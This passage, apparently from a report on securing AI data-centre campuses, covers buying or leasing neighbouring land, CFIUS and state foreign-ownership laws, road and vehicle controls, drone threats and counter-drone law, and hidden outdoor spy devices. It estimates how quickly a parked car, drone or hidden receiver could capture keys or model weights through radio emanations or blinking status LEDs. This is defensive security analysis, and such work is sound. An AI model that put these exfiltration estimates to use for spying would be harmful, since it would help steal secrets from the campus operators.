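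Buying neighbouring land gives the operator the most control over it, but other people may keep rights in it. Texas law counts easements, mineral rights and water rights as interests in land, according to the National Law Review, and each can belong to someone other than the owner of the surface. In many states, the owner of the oil under a field may enter the field and drill. An operator that buys farmland in Texas or Louisiana should therefore find out who owns the minerals.

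After buying land, operators often let a farmer keep working it. A farmer with a lease may be able to keep guards out, so the lease needs the same search clauses as a lease for a contractor's yard. A licence to grow crops avoids this problem because it lets the farmer use the field while the operator keeps possession.

A neighbour can also refuse to sell. For a block of 500 by 1,000 metres, widening the margin from 120 to 1,200 metres takes about 1,900 more acres, which could belong to dozens of families. A single refusal leaves a gap, and even a 12-acre plot, only 0.6% of the whole zone, could give a spy the one good receiver site they need.

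Governments can use eminent domain to take private property for public use in return for compensation. Collins (2026), in *70% of Americans don't want data centers built nearby*, reported that landowners are losing property this way to make room for data-centre infrastructure. Taking land to protect one company from eavesdroppers would probably be harder to justify as a public use than taking it for a power line.

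**A lease** can give the operator nearly the same control as ownership for a fixed period, since a tenant can normally keep strangers out. It suits a field the operator needs only until it finishes shielding a hall. The lease should last as long as the secrets on that side of the campus need protection, and the operator should check which buildings and rights of entry the landlord has kept.

**An easement** is a right over land that someone else owns. Power companies use easements to run lines across farms, and conservation groups use them to prevent building. Conservation easements commonly let the group enter to check that the owner has kept to the terms, so there is precedent for a right to inspect. An operator could pay a farmer for the right to search a strip of land at any hour and remove unauthorized electronics. If the operator records the easement properly, it usually binds later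 owners too. This could be the cheapest way to make a farm open to inspection, but farmers may not want guards in their barns at night, and a right to search the farmhouse would be even harder to get.

A **restrictive covenant** is a promise about how an owner will use land, such as not putting up a tall building. If the neighbour breaks the promise, the operator can ask a court for an order, but it must first discover the breach. The covenant alone gives the operator no right to enter the land, and a receiver inside a shed can't be seen from the fence. Federal telecommunications rules also override many private bans on television aerials and small satellite dishes, which weakens covenants against antennas. Covenants are more useful for keeping out silos, towers and new houses that would give a receiver height or cover.

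The operator should check each deed against a map of its halls before signing. An easement that covers a field but not the farmyard may exclude the only building with electricity to power a receiver.

### Federal review of foreign buyers

The main federal reviewer is the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies that can refer a purchase to the president, who can block it. Its powers over land, which date from a 2018 law, cover ports and land close to military bases or other sensitive US government property.

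Under a November 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024), CFIUS can review foreign purchases and leases within one mile of the bases on one list and within 100 miles of those on another. The rule added 59 bases. Several members of the public asked for a complete ban on foreign land purchases, or on foreign building within 100 miles of a base, but the Treasury refused because CFIUS has to judge each deal on its own facts.

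A privately owned AI campus does not create a protected zone around itself. Data centres come up in CFIUS cases mostly as what the foreign investor is buying. ArentFox Schiff's *From Server Farms to Security Concerns*, a law firm's guide, explains that investment in a data-centre business can fall under review if the site is at a submarine cable landing, or if the business develops critical technology or holds sensitive personal data about Americans. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advises developers to check whether their sites are near listed bases. That advice is meant for companies with foreign investors, but it also matters to an operator worried about its neighbours, because CFIUS can review a foreign purchase of the farm next door if the campus is well inside a base's 100-mile zone.

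Campuses on federal land have a better claim to CFIUS coverage. ArentFox Schiff notes that a May 2025 executive order directed that AI data centres at Department of Energy sites be treated as "critical defense facilities". According to the 2024 rule, CFIUS may add government properties other than bases to its lists. Until it does, a campus at Idaho National Laboratory would have to rely on the general wording of the law or on a listed base nearby.

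The government may widen these powers. Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026) reports that land deals remain a small share of CFIUS's cases but a key focus. It adds that current federal policy calls for considering broader authority over land near sensitive facilities. A bill introduced in May 2026 would have the federal cybersecurity agency identify which data centres count as critical infrastructure, but would not by itself prevent anyone from buying adjacent land.

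Filing a land deal with CFIUS is voluntary. A buyer who doesn't file may later be forced to sell, but owns the land until then.

### The mine beside a missile base

The best example of a forced sale is near Cheyenne, Wyoming. In June 2022 MineOne, a company ultimately majority-owned by Chinese nationals, bought 12.06 acres within a mile of F.E. Warren Air Force Base, which houses nuclear missiles. It then installed specialised computers on the site to mine cryptocurrency.

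President Biden ordered MineOne to leave the site on 13 May 2024. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Regarding the Acquisition of Certain Real Property of Cheyenne Leads by MineOne* (2024), cites the site's proximity to the base and foreign-made equipment "potentially capable of facilitating surveillance and espionage activities". It does not accuse MineOne of spying. CFIUS had considered a negotiated agreement but concluded that it could not get one that was effective and verifiable.

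The terms were strict:

- MineOne had 90 days to remove all its equipment, along with any improvements it had made above or below ground.
- It had 120 days to sell the land, and CFIUS could object to the buyer.
- From the first day, it could enter only to carry out the order.
- It had to certify every week that it was complying.
- Government staff could inspect the property and the company's computers, networks and records on reasonable notice.

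This was the first time a president had used the 2018 land powers to ban a purchase, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *President Biden Issues Order Requiring Chinese Owner to Divest Cryptocurrency Mining Facility* (2024). Days earlier, a US company, CleanSpark, had agreed to buy MineOne's two Cheyenne sites for $18.75 million. It completed the purchase that summer, according to The Energy Mag's *CleanSpark Acquires 75MW Cheyenne Bitcoin Mining Sites* (2024).

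The order includes the two powers that inspectable space requires, inspection and removal, but it gave them to the government, and only 23 months after the purchase. Nobody filed the purchase with CFIUS until its staff had investigated it after a tip from the public. Over those 23 months, a receiver collecting 1 bit per second would gather about 7.5 megabytes, which is a tiny fraction of a large model's weights but enough for more than 200,000 keys. At 1 kilobit per second, it would gather about 7.5 gigabytes, enough for a small model.

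MineOne's site was in a 620-acre business park whose other occupants include Microsoft, according to CoStar's *Wyoming Data Center Site Up for Grabs*. Any neighbour worried about MineOne benefited from CFIUS's land powers, which applied only because the site was close enough to a missile base.

CFIUS invites tips, so an operator can at least report a suspicious sale. It should do so as soon as it learns of the sale, because the review takes time.

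### State laws

States have moved faster than the federal government. Counts vary with the definition used. ArentFox Schiff found at least 28 states with some limit on foreign ownership of land or critical infrastructure, while Barnes & Thornburg's *Indiana Restricts Real Property Investments by Foreign Adversaries* counts more than 30, excluding Indiana. According to MultiState, 15 states passed new laws in 2025.

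Many laws that mention data centres or critical infrastructure concern who owns or runs the facility. Florida bars public utilities from knowingly supplying large sites that certain foreign entities control. Arkansas prohibits foreign parties from controlling data centres. A 2026 law described by the Louisiana Legislature limits foreign operational control of critical infrastructure. None of these provisions stops a foreign buyer from acquiring a house across the road from a facility.

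Laws about land help more, as the table shows.

| State | Main restriction on land | Use to an AI campus |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Foreign adversaries may not hold a substantial interest in land or operate surveillance equipment on it | Covers the whole state |
| Florida | Buyers from seven countries may not own land within 10 miles of bases or critical infrastructure | Depends on what is nearby |
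| Indiana | Limits on farmland, extended in July 2026 to homes and commercial property | Covers most kinds of neighbour |
| Texas | Governments, companies and some people tied to four countries may not acquire land | Does not cover leases under a year |

JD Supra's *Increasing Regulation on Foreign Ownership of United States Real Estate* reports that Florida's law survived a challenge in a federal appeals court in November 2025. ArentFox Schiff describes the ruling more narrowly, as upholding the law's registration and affidavit requirements.

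Under a ten-mile rule, a data centre has its own zone only if it meets the definition of critical infrastructure. The Wyoming Legislative Service Office (2024) describes one such rule in its survey of other states, which protects facilities including gas-processing plants, telephone exchanges and airports. A campus within ten miles of an airport would be covered in that state whether or not the law mentions data centres. A model law in the Heritage Foundation's *An Act to Scrutinize Foreign Adversary Real Estate Purchases* leaves the distance blank for each state to fill in.

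The Texas law has a serious gap for this purpose because it excludes leases of less than a year. Someone could rent a farmhouse for 11 months, far longer than a receiver might need to collect a cryptographic key. The law also exempts US citizens and permanent residents.

Arizona's law comes closest to what an operator needs. The Arizona Legislature's *Senate Bill 1683* (2026), signed in June, bans land purchases by foreign adversaries and their agents. It also bars them from installing, operating or receiving data from antennas, sensors or surveillance devices on any land in the state, even temporarily and with the owner's permission. "Agent" includes anyone who acts at the direction of a foreign adversary involved in espionage. The bill defines an antenna as equipment used to provide wireless services, which excludes an eavesdropper's antenna, but its broader definition of a surveillance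 device includes anything that can be used for "electronic monitoring".

If Arizona's attorney general reasonably suspects a violation, the state can seek an immediate injunction and ask a court to order the device forfeited and removed at the violator's expense. An agent who violates the law commits a felony. From January 2027, owners of critical infrastructure must also tell the state if they suspect that a lease or licence has let a foreign adversary install equipment on their property. Knowingly making a false report is a crime. The operator still has no right to cross the boundary, and the law does not cover competitors that are domestic or from friendly countries.

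### Finding out who the neighbours are

An operator can't report a foreign neighbour it doesn't know about. Deeds are public in the US, but a deed may name a shell company. The federal Agricultural Foreign Investment Disclosure Act requires many foreign holders of farmland to report their interests, but it exempts leases shorter than ten years.

The government has proposed tightening the law. According to *USDA Reopens AFIDA Comment Period*, a December 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, only leases shorter than one year would remain exempt, and holders from foreign adversaries would have to report leases of any length. Foreign holders of easements would also lose an exemption, and filings would have to include a digital map of the land. The public can comment until 11 December. According to the National Law Review, the agriculture department's homeland security office would compare the filings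 with the work of reviewers such as CFIUS.

The rule would require disclosure but not permission, and a spy using a false identity is unlikely to file truthfully. It would mainly help an operator identify ordinary foreign owners early. Wiley notes that some data-centre companies have themselves filed late.

For a campus with a few dozen neighbours, asking them may work better than searching records. An operator that knows the local farmers will probably hear about a sale, a new tenant or an odd request to rent a barn before any agency does.

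### What a nuclear plant controls

The exclusion areas around US nuclear plants offer a model of firm control over land. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), the plant's licensee must have the "authority to determine all activities including exclusion or removal of personnel and property". CustomsMobile, which republishes federal regulations, showed the same definition when it last checked for updates in February 2026. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's web page *Physical Protection Areas* says that fences and guard posts are not required if the licensee controls the area.

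The licensee has broader authority than an AI operator usually does. It covers property as well as people, so the licensee can have a stranger's box taken away. The licensee must also show the regulator that it has this authority, whereas nobody checks a private campus's claim to control its margin.

A public highway, railway or waterway may cross a nuclear exclusion area if it is not so close that it interferes with the plant's normal operation, and if the licensee has arranged for someone to control traffic in an emergency. This is sensible for radiation, because passing cars are in danger only during an accident, when police can close the road. The same rule would not protect an AI campus from eavesdropping, because a passing car could carry a receiver on any ordinary day and no alarm would show when to close the road.

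The method for choosing the size of the area is more useful. Under the eCFR's *Determination of exclusion area, low population zone, and population center distance*, the applicant assumes a release of radioactive material and calculates how far it would spread. The area must be large enough that a person standing at its boundary for two hours would receive no more than a set dose. An AI operator could similarly require that a receiver at the boundary collect no more than a set number of bits in a set period. That period should be the time guards need to notice a receiver and get it removed, which could be months on a neighbour's land.

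### Who can change a road

The state, county, city or township that maintains a public road either owns the road or holds a right of way over the land, so the campus operator can't close it. The powers differ by state, but there are usually four options.

The road authority can close the road permanently by giving up the public's right of way, which lawyers call vacating or abandoning the road. It normally has to give notice, hold a hearing and decide that the public no longer needs the route. Neighbours can object, especially if they would lose access to their own land. After closure, the land often passes to the owners on either side. An operator that owns both sides could then search it, though utilities usually keep the right to reach any pipes and cables underneath.

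The operator can offer to build a replacement road further away and hand it over to the public. This costs more than closing the existing road but leaves drivers with a route, so the authority may find it easier to approve. Moving the road is simplest before the campus is built, when the developer is already negotiating over junctions and lorry traffic.

The road authority can ban parking or stopping along a stretch of road and put up signs. Police or parking officers enforce the ban and can usually have a vehicle towed. A campus operator can request a ban but can't impose one.

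With the road authority's consent, the operator can install a ditch, kerb or guard rail to keep cars from parking on the verge. Drivers still need somewhere to pull over in a breakdown, so the authority may insist on a lay-by, which the operator would want as far from the data halls as possible.

A ban on stopping limits a vehicle's time in range to the time it takes to drive through. Suppose a straight road passes 60 metres from a rack whose exclusion radius is 120 metres. About 208 metres of the road are within range, and a car at 80 kilometres an hour covers them in 9 seconds, long enough to receive 9 bits at 1 bit per second. With a radius of 1,200 metres, 2.4 kilometres of road are in range and each pass takes 108 seconds. At the same rate, a driver who passed twice a day would be in range long enough to collect a 256-bit key by the second day, if a hidden sender kept repeating it.

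Parking rules are worth having when the radius is short or the leak is slow, but they do little against a fast covert channel or a commuter with a reason to use the road every day.

### What guards can do about a parked car

On the operator's own land, guards can tell a driver to leave and can usually have an abandoned car towed. On a public verge, they have roughly the same rights as anyone else. They can look at the car, photograph it from where they may lawfully stand, write down its number plate and ask the driver what they are doing, though the driver doesn't have to answer.

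Guards generally can't search the car, seize anything in it or make the driver move it. Most states allow some form of citizen's arrest, but only under narrow conditions, and neither sitting in a parked car nor having an antenna is a crime. A guard who detains someone without good grounds risks a lawsuit or a criminal charge.

The police can do more. They can order a car away if it is parked illegally or blocking traffic, but to search it without consent, they typically need good reason to believe it contains evidence of a crime. A guard's report that a van has been outside an AI campus for three hours would not usually be enough. It may also be unclear whether the eavesdropping is illegal, since US wiretapping law protects communications, and a computer's accidental radio noise may not count as one. A covert channel is an easier case because someone must have tampered with the computer.

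The operator should talk to the local sheriff before it needs to report a suspicious vehicle. *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge* (Goldenberg, 2026) argues that police chiefs and sheriffs need to be included in decisions about data center security, and need industry support to plan and train. An agreement could cover whom the guards call, how soon a deputy can reach the road at night, and when to involve the FBI. A rural county may have only a few deputies on duty. If the nearest is 40 minutes away, the operator should assume that a receiver in any car can collect signals for at least that long.

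A written log also helps because it can show that a van returns at the same hour every week. A single visit means little, but a regular pattern gives the police something to investigate.

### Vehicles inside the fence

The operator has far more authority over vehicles that enter the site, because it can require a search before entry, turn away any driver who refuses, and decide where vehicles park and how long they stay. But a lorry at a loading bay may be only 10 metres from the nearest racks, and in free space a signal is 144 times as powerful at that distance as at 120 metres. There may be only a wall in between, and ModelSpy worked through a concrete wall at short range.

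Searching every vehicle thoroughly takes a lot of labour. If a construction project the size of Abilene's brings in 500 vehicles a day and each search takes a guard 10 minutes, the searches take 83 hours a day, or more than ten eight-hour shifts. They would also be difficult because a modern lorry has radios, cameras, a satellite receiver and a mobile-data link as standard, so a guard can't treat an antenna as suspicious in itself.

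It is easier to keep most vehicles away from the halls. Construction workers can park beyond the exclusion radius and take the operator's bus. Suppliers can unload at a warehouse near the gate, and the operator's vehicles can carry the goods to the halls. If a trailer has to reach the loading bay, one of the operator's drivers can collect it from the gate, so the supplier's cab and its electronics stay outside.

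Dwell time varies as much inside the fence as outside. A courier may stay for ten minutes, while a supplier's trailer can stand at a bay all weekend and a contractor's site office for a year. Like a neighbouring building, the site office has mains power and a lockable door, and it is perhaps 30 metres from the nearest rack. It warrants the same questions as a barn across the road, but the operator can answer them more easily because the construction contract can include a right to search.

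Some vehicles won't fit these rules. A crane has to stand beside the hall it is building and can lift a receiver well above the walls and banks that would block reception on the ground. Fuel tankers have to reach the backup generators, which often stand next to the halls, but guards can escort the tankers and limit how long they stay. Fire engines and ambulances can't wait at the gate for a search, so the operator has to accept a small risk from them and check afterwards that they left nothing behind.

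## Drones over and beside the campus

Guards can turn a lorry away at the gate, but a drone can fly over it. The second premise holds only if the operator controls the air as well as the ground, and its legal position in the air is much weaker.

Drones are also common. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US airspace, had registered 837,513 of them by April 2026, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Safer Skies Act Paves the Way for Drone Defense in the US* (2026). Presumably almost none of their owners are spies, which makes a spy's drone harder to pick out.

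### What height adds

A receiver at ground level usually has something in its way, such as the planted earth bank along Haggerty Road at Van Buren. A drone can fly above fences, banks and trees. It also has a line of sight to the roof, where a data hall may have large openings for air and pipes, hidden from the road.

Most small drones in the US may fly no higher than 400 feet, or about 120 metres. A drone at that height directly above a rack is 120 metres from it. If the drone moves 500 metres to one side, the straight-line distance is

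√(120² + 500²) ≈ 514 metres.

The table applies this to the server in the earlier worked example, inside a building that weakens its signal by 20 dB. It assumes the same receiver in each position and a roof that weakens the signal as much as the walls do.

| Position of the receiver | Distance | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m above flat ground, 500 m to one side | 500 m | −20 dB |
| 120 m up, 500 m to one side | 514 m | 9 dB |
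| 120 m up, directly overhead | 120 m | 22 dB |

The first two receivers are almost equally far away, but the drone receives a signal 29 dB stronger because its height avoids most of the loss caused by ground reflections.

Buying land doesn't help against a drone directly overhead. An operator with a 1,200-metre margin on every side still has at most 120 metres between its racks and a drone overhead at the usual legal height limit. The pilot may also fly much lower. A drone 40 metres above the ground would be about 26 metres above the roof of a 46-foot (14-metre) hall.

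### What a drone gives up

A drone can carry only a light load for a short time. The DJI Matrice 600, a large commercial model, can lift about 6 kilograms but hovers for only about 16 minutes with that load. In that time, a receiver collecting 1 bit per second could capture three 256-bit keys. Even at 1 megabit per second, collecting a terabyte of weights would take more than 8,000 flights.

Short flights also limit how much signal a drone can average. Ranking guesses for a single weight from 120 metres away would take nine years of recordings, or roughly 300,000 flights. A model's structure would be easier to recover, since ModelSpy might need less than a minute of signal at that distance.

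A hovering drone can also drift by a few tens of centimetres. This makes little difference at 100 megahertz, where the wavelength is 3 metres. At 5 gigahertz the wavelength is only 6 centimetres, so the same drift shifts the signal's timing by several cycles and makes repeated recordings harder to line up.

The drone's antenna has to be small, and its motors, power electronics and radio create electrical noise next to the receiver. If the antenna had 10 dB less gain than the one in the worked example and the drone's noise raised the background by 10 dB, the signal-to-noise ratio would fall to 2 dB overhead and −11 dB at 500 metres to one side. Both 10 dB figures are illustrative, and the loss of antenna gain should be smaller at the clock speeds of AI chips, where a small antenna can be more directional.

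A drone is therefore a poor way to steal weights by radio. It could more realistically pick up a key that a hidden transmitter sends repeatedly.

### The disk-drive light

The best-known experiment with a drone as a receiver used light. In *LED-it-GO*, Guri, Zadov and colleagues (2017) showed that malware can control the small light that flickers when a computer's disk drive is busy, blinking it up to 5,800 times a second, too fast for anyone to notice. Even slower signals may not arouse suspicion, because the light flickers in normal use. In *Jumping Air Gaps*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2018) quotes a description of a version in which a camera on a quadcopter read the light from outside a nearby window.

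The data rate depends on the receiver:

| Receiver | Maximum rate | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Security camera, webcam or ordinary digital SLR | 15 bit/s | 17 seconds |
| Smartphone | 15–60 bit/s | 4–17 seconds |
| Action camera | 100–120 bit/s | 2–3 seconds |
| Light sensor | Up to 4,000 bit/s | 0.06 seconds |

Guri and colleagues list drone cameras among the receivers they tested, but give no separate distance or rate for them. At night, they could identify the light from 20 metres away, outside the building, and they note that a zoom lens would extend the range. They measured the top rate with light sensors placed between zero and several metres from the computer, so a drone outside would probably be limited to the slower camera rates.

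*xLED* (2017), a study of network switches and routers, reported leaking data at more than 1,000 bits per second through a single status LED. A terabyte would take about 250 years at that rate, but a data hall can have thousands of these LEDs, far more than an office.

The method depends on a clear view of the light, so it doesn't work on a hall without windows. If the operator follows the SL5 draft's rules on windows, a drone could see in only through the doors. A loading bay left open on a warm evening could give it a view of the racks, but screens inside the bay would block that view. Covering or disconnecting the lights is also cheap, as Guri and colleagues point out, though technicians use some of them to find faults.

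### Drones on a roof

In 2022, security researcher Greg Linares described an intrusion at a US financial company that involved two drones. SoS-VO's *Airborne Drones Are Dropping Cyber-Spy Exploits in the Wild* summarises his account. The company noticed unusual network traffic, and its staff traced a Wi-Fi signal to the roof. There they found a modified DJI Phantom carrying a device for attacking Wi-Fi networks, and a modified Matrice 600 carrying a Raspberry Pi and other equipment.

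The story is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Linares did not take part in the investigation but had spoken to people who did, according to a report in The Register quoted in Slashdot's *How Wi-Fi Spy Drones Snooped On Financial Firm*. Someone affiliated with the company confirmed the account to The Register, but neither that person nor the company has been named publicly.

Even if it is accurate, the target was Wi-Fi, as with the car in The Hague. Wi-Peep, a research drone described in *WiFi loophole allows drones to see through walls* (Johnston, 2022), also targets Wi-Fi. It locates phones and laptops inside a building by sending them a signal that they automatically answer, so it couldn't locate anything in a hall with no wireless devices.

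More importantly, the drones had landed, which removes most of a drone's disadvantages. The motors stop, so they no longer drain the battery, shake the antenna or add electrical noise. The Matrice 600 carries about 600 watt-hours of batteries. With half of that reserved for the flight home, the rest could run a 10-watt receiver for 30 hours, more than 100 times as long as the drone can hover with a full load.

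The roof is also the closest place outside the hall. A receiver 12 metres above a rack gets a signal 20 dB stronger than one 120 metres away, before counting any difference in how much the roof and walls weaken the signal. A drone could also leave a small receiver on the roof and fly away, so dwell time would depend only on the receiver's power supply.

People have successfully used drones to make deliveries into prisons. Georgia's prison service reported three drone sightings between 2013 and 2016, and 300 in 2018 alone. The FAA (2026) cites these figures in a proposed rule and adds that reported incidents are probably a fraction of the real number. Unlike most prison deliveries, a receiver left on a data hall doesn't need anyone inside to collect it.

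The operator can at least inspect its own roof. Guards who find a drone there should still call the police before moving it, because US law treats it as an aircraft and damaging an aircraft can be a federal crime. In the Linares account, staff found the drones by tracing their Wi-Fi signal. A receiver that doesn't transmit could not be traced this way, so the operator needs cameras that cover the whole roof, including the gaps between cooling units.

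### Detecting a drone

Guards can't rely on their eyes and ears to detect drones. A drone that makes 70 decibels of noise at 1 metre would be at about 28 decibels at 120 metres. The Saline settlement allows the campus to make 55 decibels at the property line, so the noise of the cooling fans would make the drone inaudible.

Each type of detector has a different weakness:

| Method | What it picks up | Main weakness at a campus |
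|---|---|---|
| Remote ID receiver | The drone's own identification broadcast | Misses any drone that doesn't broadcast |
| Radio sensor | Control and video signals | Misses a drone that isn't transmitting |
| Radar | Reflections from the drone | Confuses drones with birds; buildings block its view |
| Camera | The drone's shape or heat | Needs a clear view and a good idea of where to look |
| Microphones | Rotor noise | Fans and generators drown it out |

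Radar range grows only with the fourth root of the target's reflecting area. If a small drone reflects a hundredth as much as a light aircraft, a radar that detects the aircraft at 10 kilometres will detect the drone at about 3 kilometres. A 3-kilometre range would still cover a large campus, but only where the radar has a clear view. A drone flying low behind the halls may not appear until it is close.

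Cameras work best once another sensor has found the target. A camera with 3,840 pixels across a 60-degree view covers a width of 577 metres at a distance of 500 metres, so a drone 35 centimetres wide is about two pixels across. Zooming in to a 3-degree view makes the drone about 50 pixels across, enough to recognise it, but the camera covers only a twentieth of the angle.

Most registered drones in the US have to broadcast Remote ID, a digital number plate that gives an identifier, the drone's position and speed, and the position of the control station or take-off point. Anyone nearby with suitable equipment can receive it. The broadcast doesn't include the owner's name, which the FAA can look up for the police, or show what the drone is carrying. Hobbyists' drones under 250 grams are generally exempt, and a spy can use a drone that doesn't broadcast.

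There are few good public figures on performance, even for Remote ID. In its proposal, the FAA asked the public for data on how far away receivers pick up the broadcasts and what makes reception worse. An operator should therefore test a system on its own site before using the manufacturer's advertised range in its security plan.

It takes many test flights to show that a drone detection system rarely misses. If the system detects every one of 30 test flights, the operator can be 95% confident only that it misses fewer than about 10% of such flights. Showing a miss rate below 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 flights without a miss. The tests should include different routes, heights, weather and types of drone, and landings on each roof.

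### Who controls the air

In the US, the federal government controls the airspace and the public has a right to travel through it. The FAA has exclusive authority over aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace, so neither a county nor an operator that owns the land can close the airspace above a campus.

In section 2209 of a 2016 law, Congress told the FAA to set up a process for restricting drones near certain fixed sites. The FAA did not publish its proposal until 6 May 2026. It was still a proposal in late August, when Swisher (2026) discussed it in *Drones are the next big security challenge for critical infrastructure*. Swisher works for SkySafe, which sells drone-tracking services.

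Under the proposal, an eligible site could apply for a restriction that would normally reach up to 400 feet and could not extend past the site's property line. At Van Buren, one equipment yard is to stand 31 metres from the northern line, so a drone hovering just outside the restriction at a height of 20 metres could be about 37 metres from the yard. The FAA has asked whether it should allow wider zones in some cases.

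Other drone restrictions are much wider. One that took effect in October 2026 covers everything within one nautical mile (1.85 kilometres) of the border with Mexico, according to *New Drone Restrictions In Place Along Southern Border* (Ryan, 2026).

An AI campus may not qualify. The proposed tests for data centres mostly concern the damage from losing a service, such as harm to national security or to several other industries. Internet exchanges and shared data centres that carry at least one terabit per second at peak could also qualify. A campus that serves millions of customers could have a good case, but an air-gapped training site would have to argue that theft of its model counts as a "compromise" of a service. It could point out that the FAA considered the harm from collecting non-public information when it wrote the criteria.

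The campus's power supply might qualify more easily. Power plants of at least 500 megawatts are eligible, as are substations of at least 500 kilovolts, or 345 kilovolts on the main Texas grid. But the FAA intends to make each zone as small as practical, so a restriction for the power plant might not cover the data halls.

Everyone with a legal interest in the land under the zone, including tenants and easement holders, would have to apply together. The FAA would not process the application until they had settled any disagreements. At Abilene, the landowner, the developer, Oracle and any utility with a right of way might all have to agree.

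There would be two kinds of restriction:

- **Standard:** many licensed operators could still cross the zone if they broadcast Remote ID, notified the site and took the shortest practicable time.
- **Special:** nobody could enter without approval from both the FAA and the agency responsible for the site. This kind would be for federal security sites and for other eligible sites that the FAA or a federal security agency sponsors.

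Ordinary commercial drone pilots would be among those allowed through a standard zone (FAA, 2026). At 15 metres a second, a drone would cross a one-kilometre campus in 67 seconds, which is too short to collect a key at 1 bit per second but long enough at 4. A special restriction would suit an AI campus better, and campuses on Department of Energy land have the most obvious sponsor for one.

Neither kind of restriction would physically stop a drone. The FAA calls the restriction a "virtual no trespassing sign" and accepts that it might not deter people with malicious intent. Its main use would be to keep law-abiding pilots away, so that guards and police could take the remaining drones more seriously.

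Some British sites have flight restrictions that extend beyond their fences. Since January 2024, drone pilots have needed permission to fly within 400 metres of closed prisons in England and Wales, and many nuclear sites have restricted airspace out to two nautical miles. The government made data centres part of Britain's critical national infrastructure in 2024, but a data centre would still need its own airspace restriction, which the government can make by regulation.

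### Who may stop a drone

A campus operator that detects a drone usually has no right to bring it down. Doing so may violate several federal criminal laws, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Jamming the drone may break the laws on radio and satellite communications, hacking its controls may break the computer-crime law, and shooting it may count as destroying an aircraft.

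Even detecting a drone may break wiretapping laws if the sensor intercepts the signals between the drone and its pilot. Radar, cameras and microphones pointed at the sky don't intercept those signals, though a radar normally needs a radio licence. Receiving Remote ID is legally safe because the broadcast is meant for the public. The FAA proposal would require every site with a restriction to have a Remote ID receiver.

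Until recently, only a few federal agencies could disable a drone in flight, according to HSToday's *New Federal Counter-Drone Rule Gives Local Police and Corrections Agencies Authority*. The SAFER SKIES Act extended this power to state and local police and prison officers. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, according to Woods Rogers' *SAFER SKIES Act Expands Domestic Counter-Drone Authority*, and the federal rule implementing it took effect on 1 July 2026.

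Under the rule, an officer must complete an online course and pass a test to detect drones. Disabling one requires a two-week residential course at an FBI centre in Alabama, and the officer may act only against a credible threat and in proportion to it. Police would have to judge whether a drone that hovers near a data hall and might be listening is a credible threat.

Only officers and employees of the agencies can qualify, which excludes a campus's private guards. By 1 July the FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, while the US has more than 3,000 counties. Certified officers may help other agencies, and infrastructure sites can have a standing plan approved for up to a year, so a campus could arrange cover in advance. But if the nearest certified officer is 40 minutes away, a loaded Matrice 600 could arrive, hover until its battery is nearly flat and leave well before the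 officer gets there.

The new powers are also insecure. They expire at the end of 2031, according to a July 2026 order from the FCC, the US communications regulator. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that the wireless industry's trade group has asked the FCC to reconsider its approach, arguing that one ruling conflicts with the agency's own interpretation of jamming.

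Congress may eventually let companies counter drones themselves. The *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act*, a 2026 bill introduced by U.S. Senator Tom Cotton, would authorize private owners of critical infrastructure to use counter-drone technology. According to Congress.wiki, the bill includes a national certification programme and limits on the equipment owners could use. The SAFER SKIES Act requires a report to Congress one year after it became law, which would be 18 December 2026. According to AAAE's *Drone Mitigation Authorities Included for State and Local Law Enforcement*, the report must cover how to extend counter-drone powers to infrastructure owners if police can't fully protect them.

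British law is similar in this respect. Police can order a pilot to land a drone, and with senior approval they can interfere with its signals, but the operator of a private site may not jam it.

For now, guards will often do better to look for the pilot than to try to stop the drone. If the drone broadcasts Remote ID, the signal may give the pilot's position. In 2015, security guards at an oil refinery in Linden, New Jersey, saw a man flying a drone nearby and walked over to him, and he accidentally crashed the drone into a truck.

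## Finding unauthorized equipment near the fence

Guards can approach a drone pilot, but a drone or a visitor may leave behind an unattended receiver. The third premise of the case for distance is that the campus operator will find such a device before it has collected enough data. Spies have hidden electronics outdoors for decades, and a few known cases give some idea of how guards find them.

### Three devices hidden outdoors

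In the 1970s the CIA planted a solar-powered receiver disguised as a tree stump in a wood near Moscow. It intercepted radar and communications signals from a nearby Soviet airbase, according to the International Spy Museum's *Tree Stump Listening Device*. The Soviet government newspaper Izvestia, as reported in The Press' *U.S. planted spy gear in plastic tree stump* (1980), wrote that the device was discovered because it was a pine stump in a grove of aspens. It added that farm workers had seen two US embassy staff driving out of an area closed to foreigners. The embassy refused to comment. The museum's account makes the device's existence fairly certain, but the detail about the aspens comes only from Izvestia.

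The British "spy rock" is better confirmed. In January 2006 Russian state television showed what appeared to be four British officials placing or retrieving a plastic rock with electronics inside, according to the Associated Press' *Ex-UK official* (2012). Six years later Jonathan Powell, who had been the prime minister's chief of staff, admitted that the accusation was true (BBC News' *UK admits spying with fake rock*). The rock was a relay, not an eavesdropping receiver. Two Russians apparently left information in it, which British diplomats collected on pocket computers (The Moscow Times' *FSB Weighs In on Spy Rock*). Powell said Russia had known about the plot for some time and was saving it for a political purpose (VOA's *Former British Official* (2012)). The footage shows that the Russians were watching the rock, but not how they found it.

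The evidence for the third case is weak. According to Ynetnews' *Sources*, Iranian troops on patrol near the underground nuclear plant at Fordow in August 2012 were reportedly checking data and telephone link terminals when they found a rock that exploded as they tried to move it. The Jerusalem Post's *Iran discovered listening device at Fordow facility* adds that the device could reportedly intercept data from the plant's computers. Both outlets took the story from the Sunday Times, which cited unnamed western intelligence sources, and Iran did not report the discovery. It is unclear whether the device picked up emanations, tapped a cable or did something else.

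None of these accounts describes an instrument detecting the equipment. In two of them, people noticed an object out of place or checked equipment they already knew about. But three cases can't show how often guards find unauthorized devices, because the ones nobody finds go unreported.

### What a hidden receiver needs

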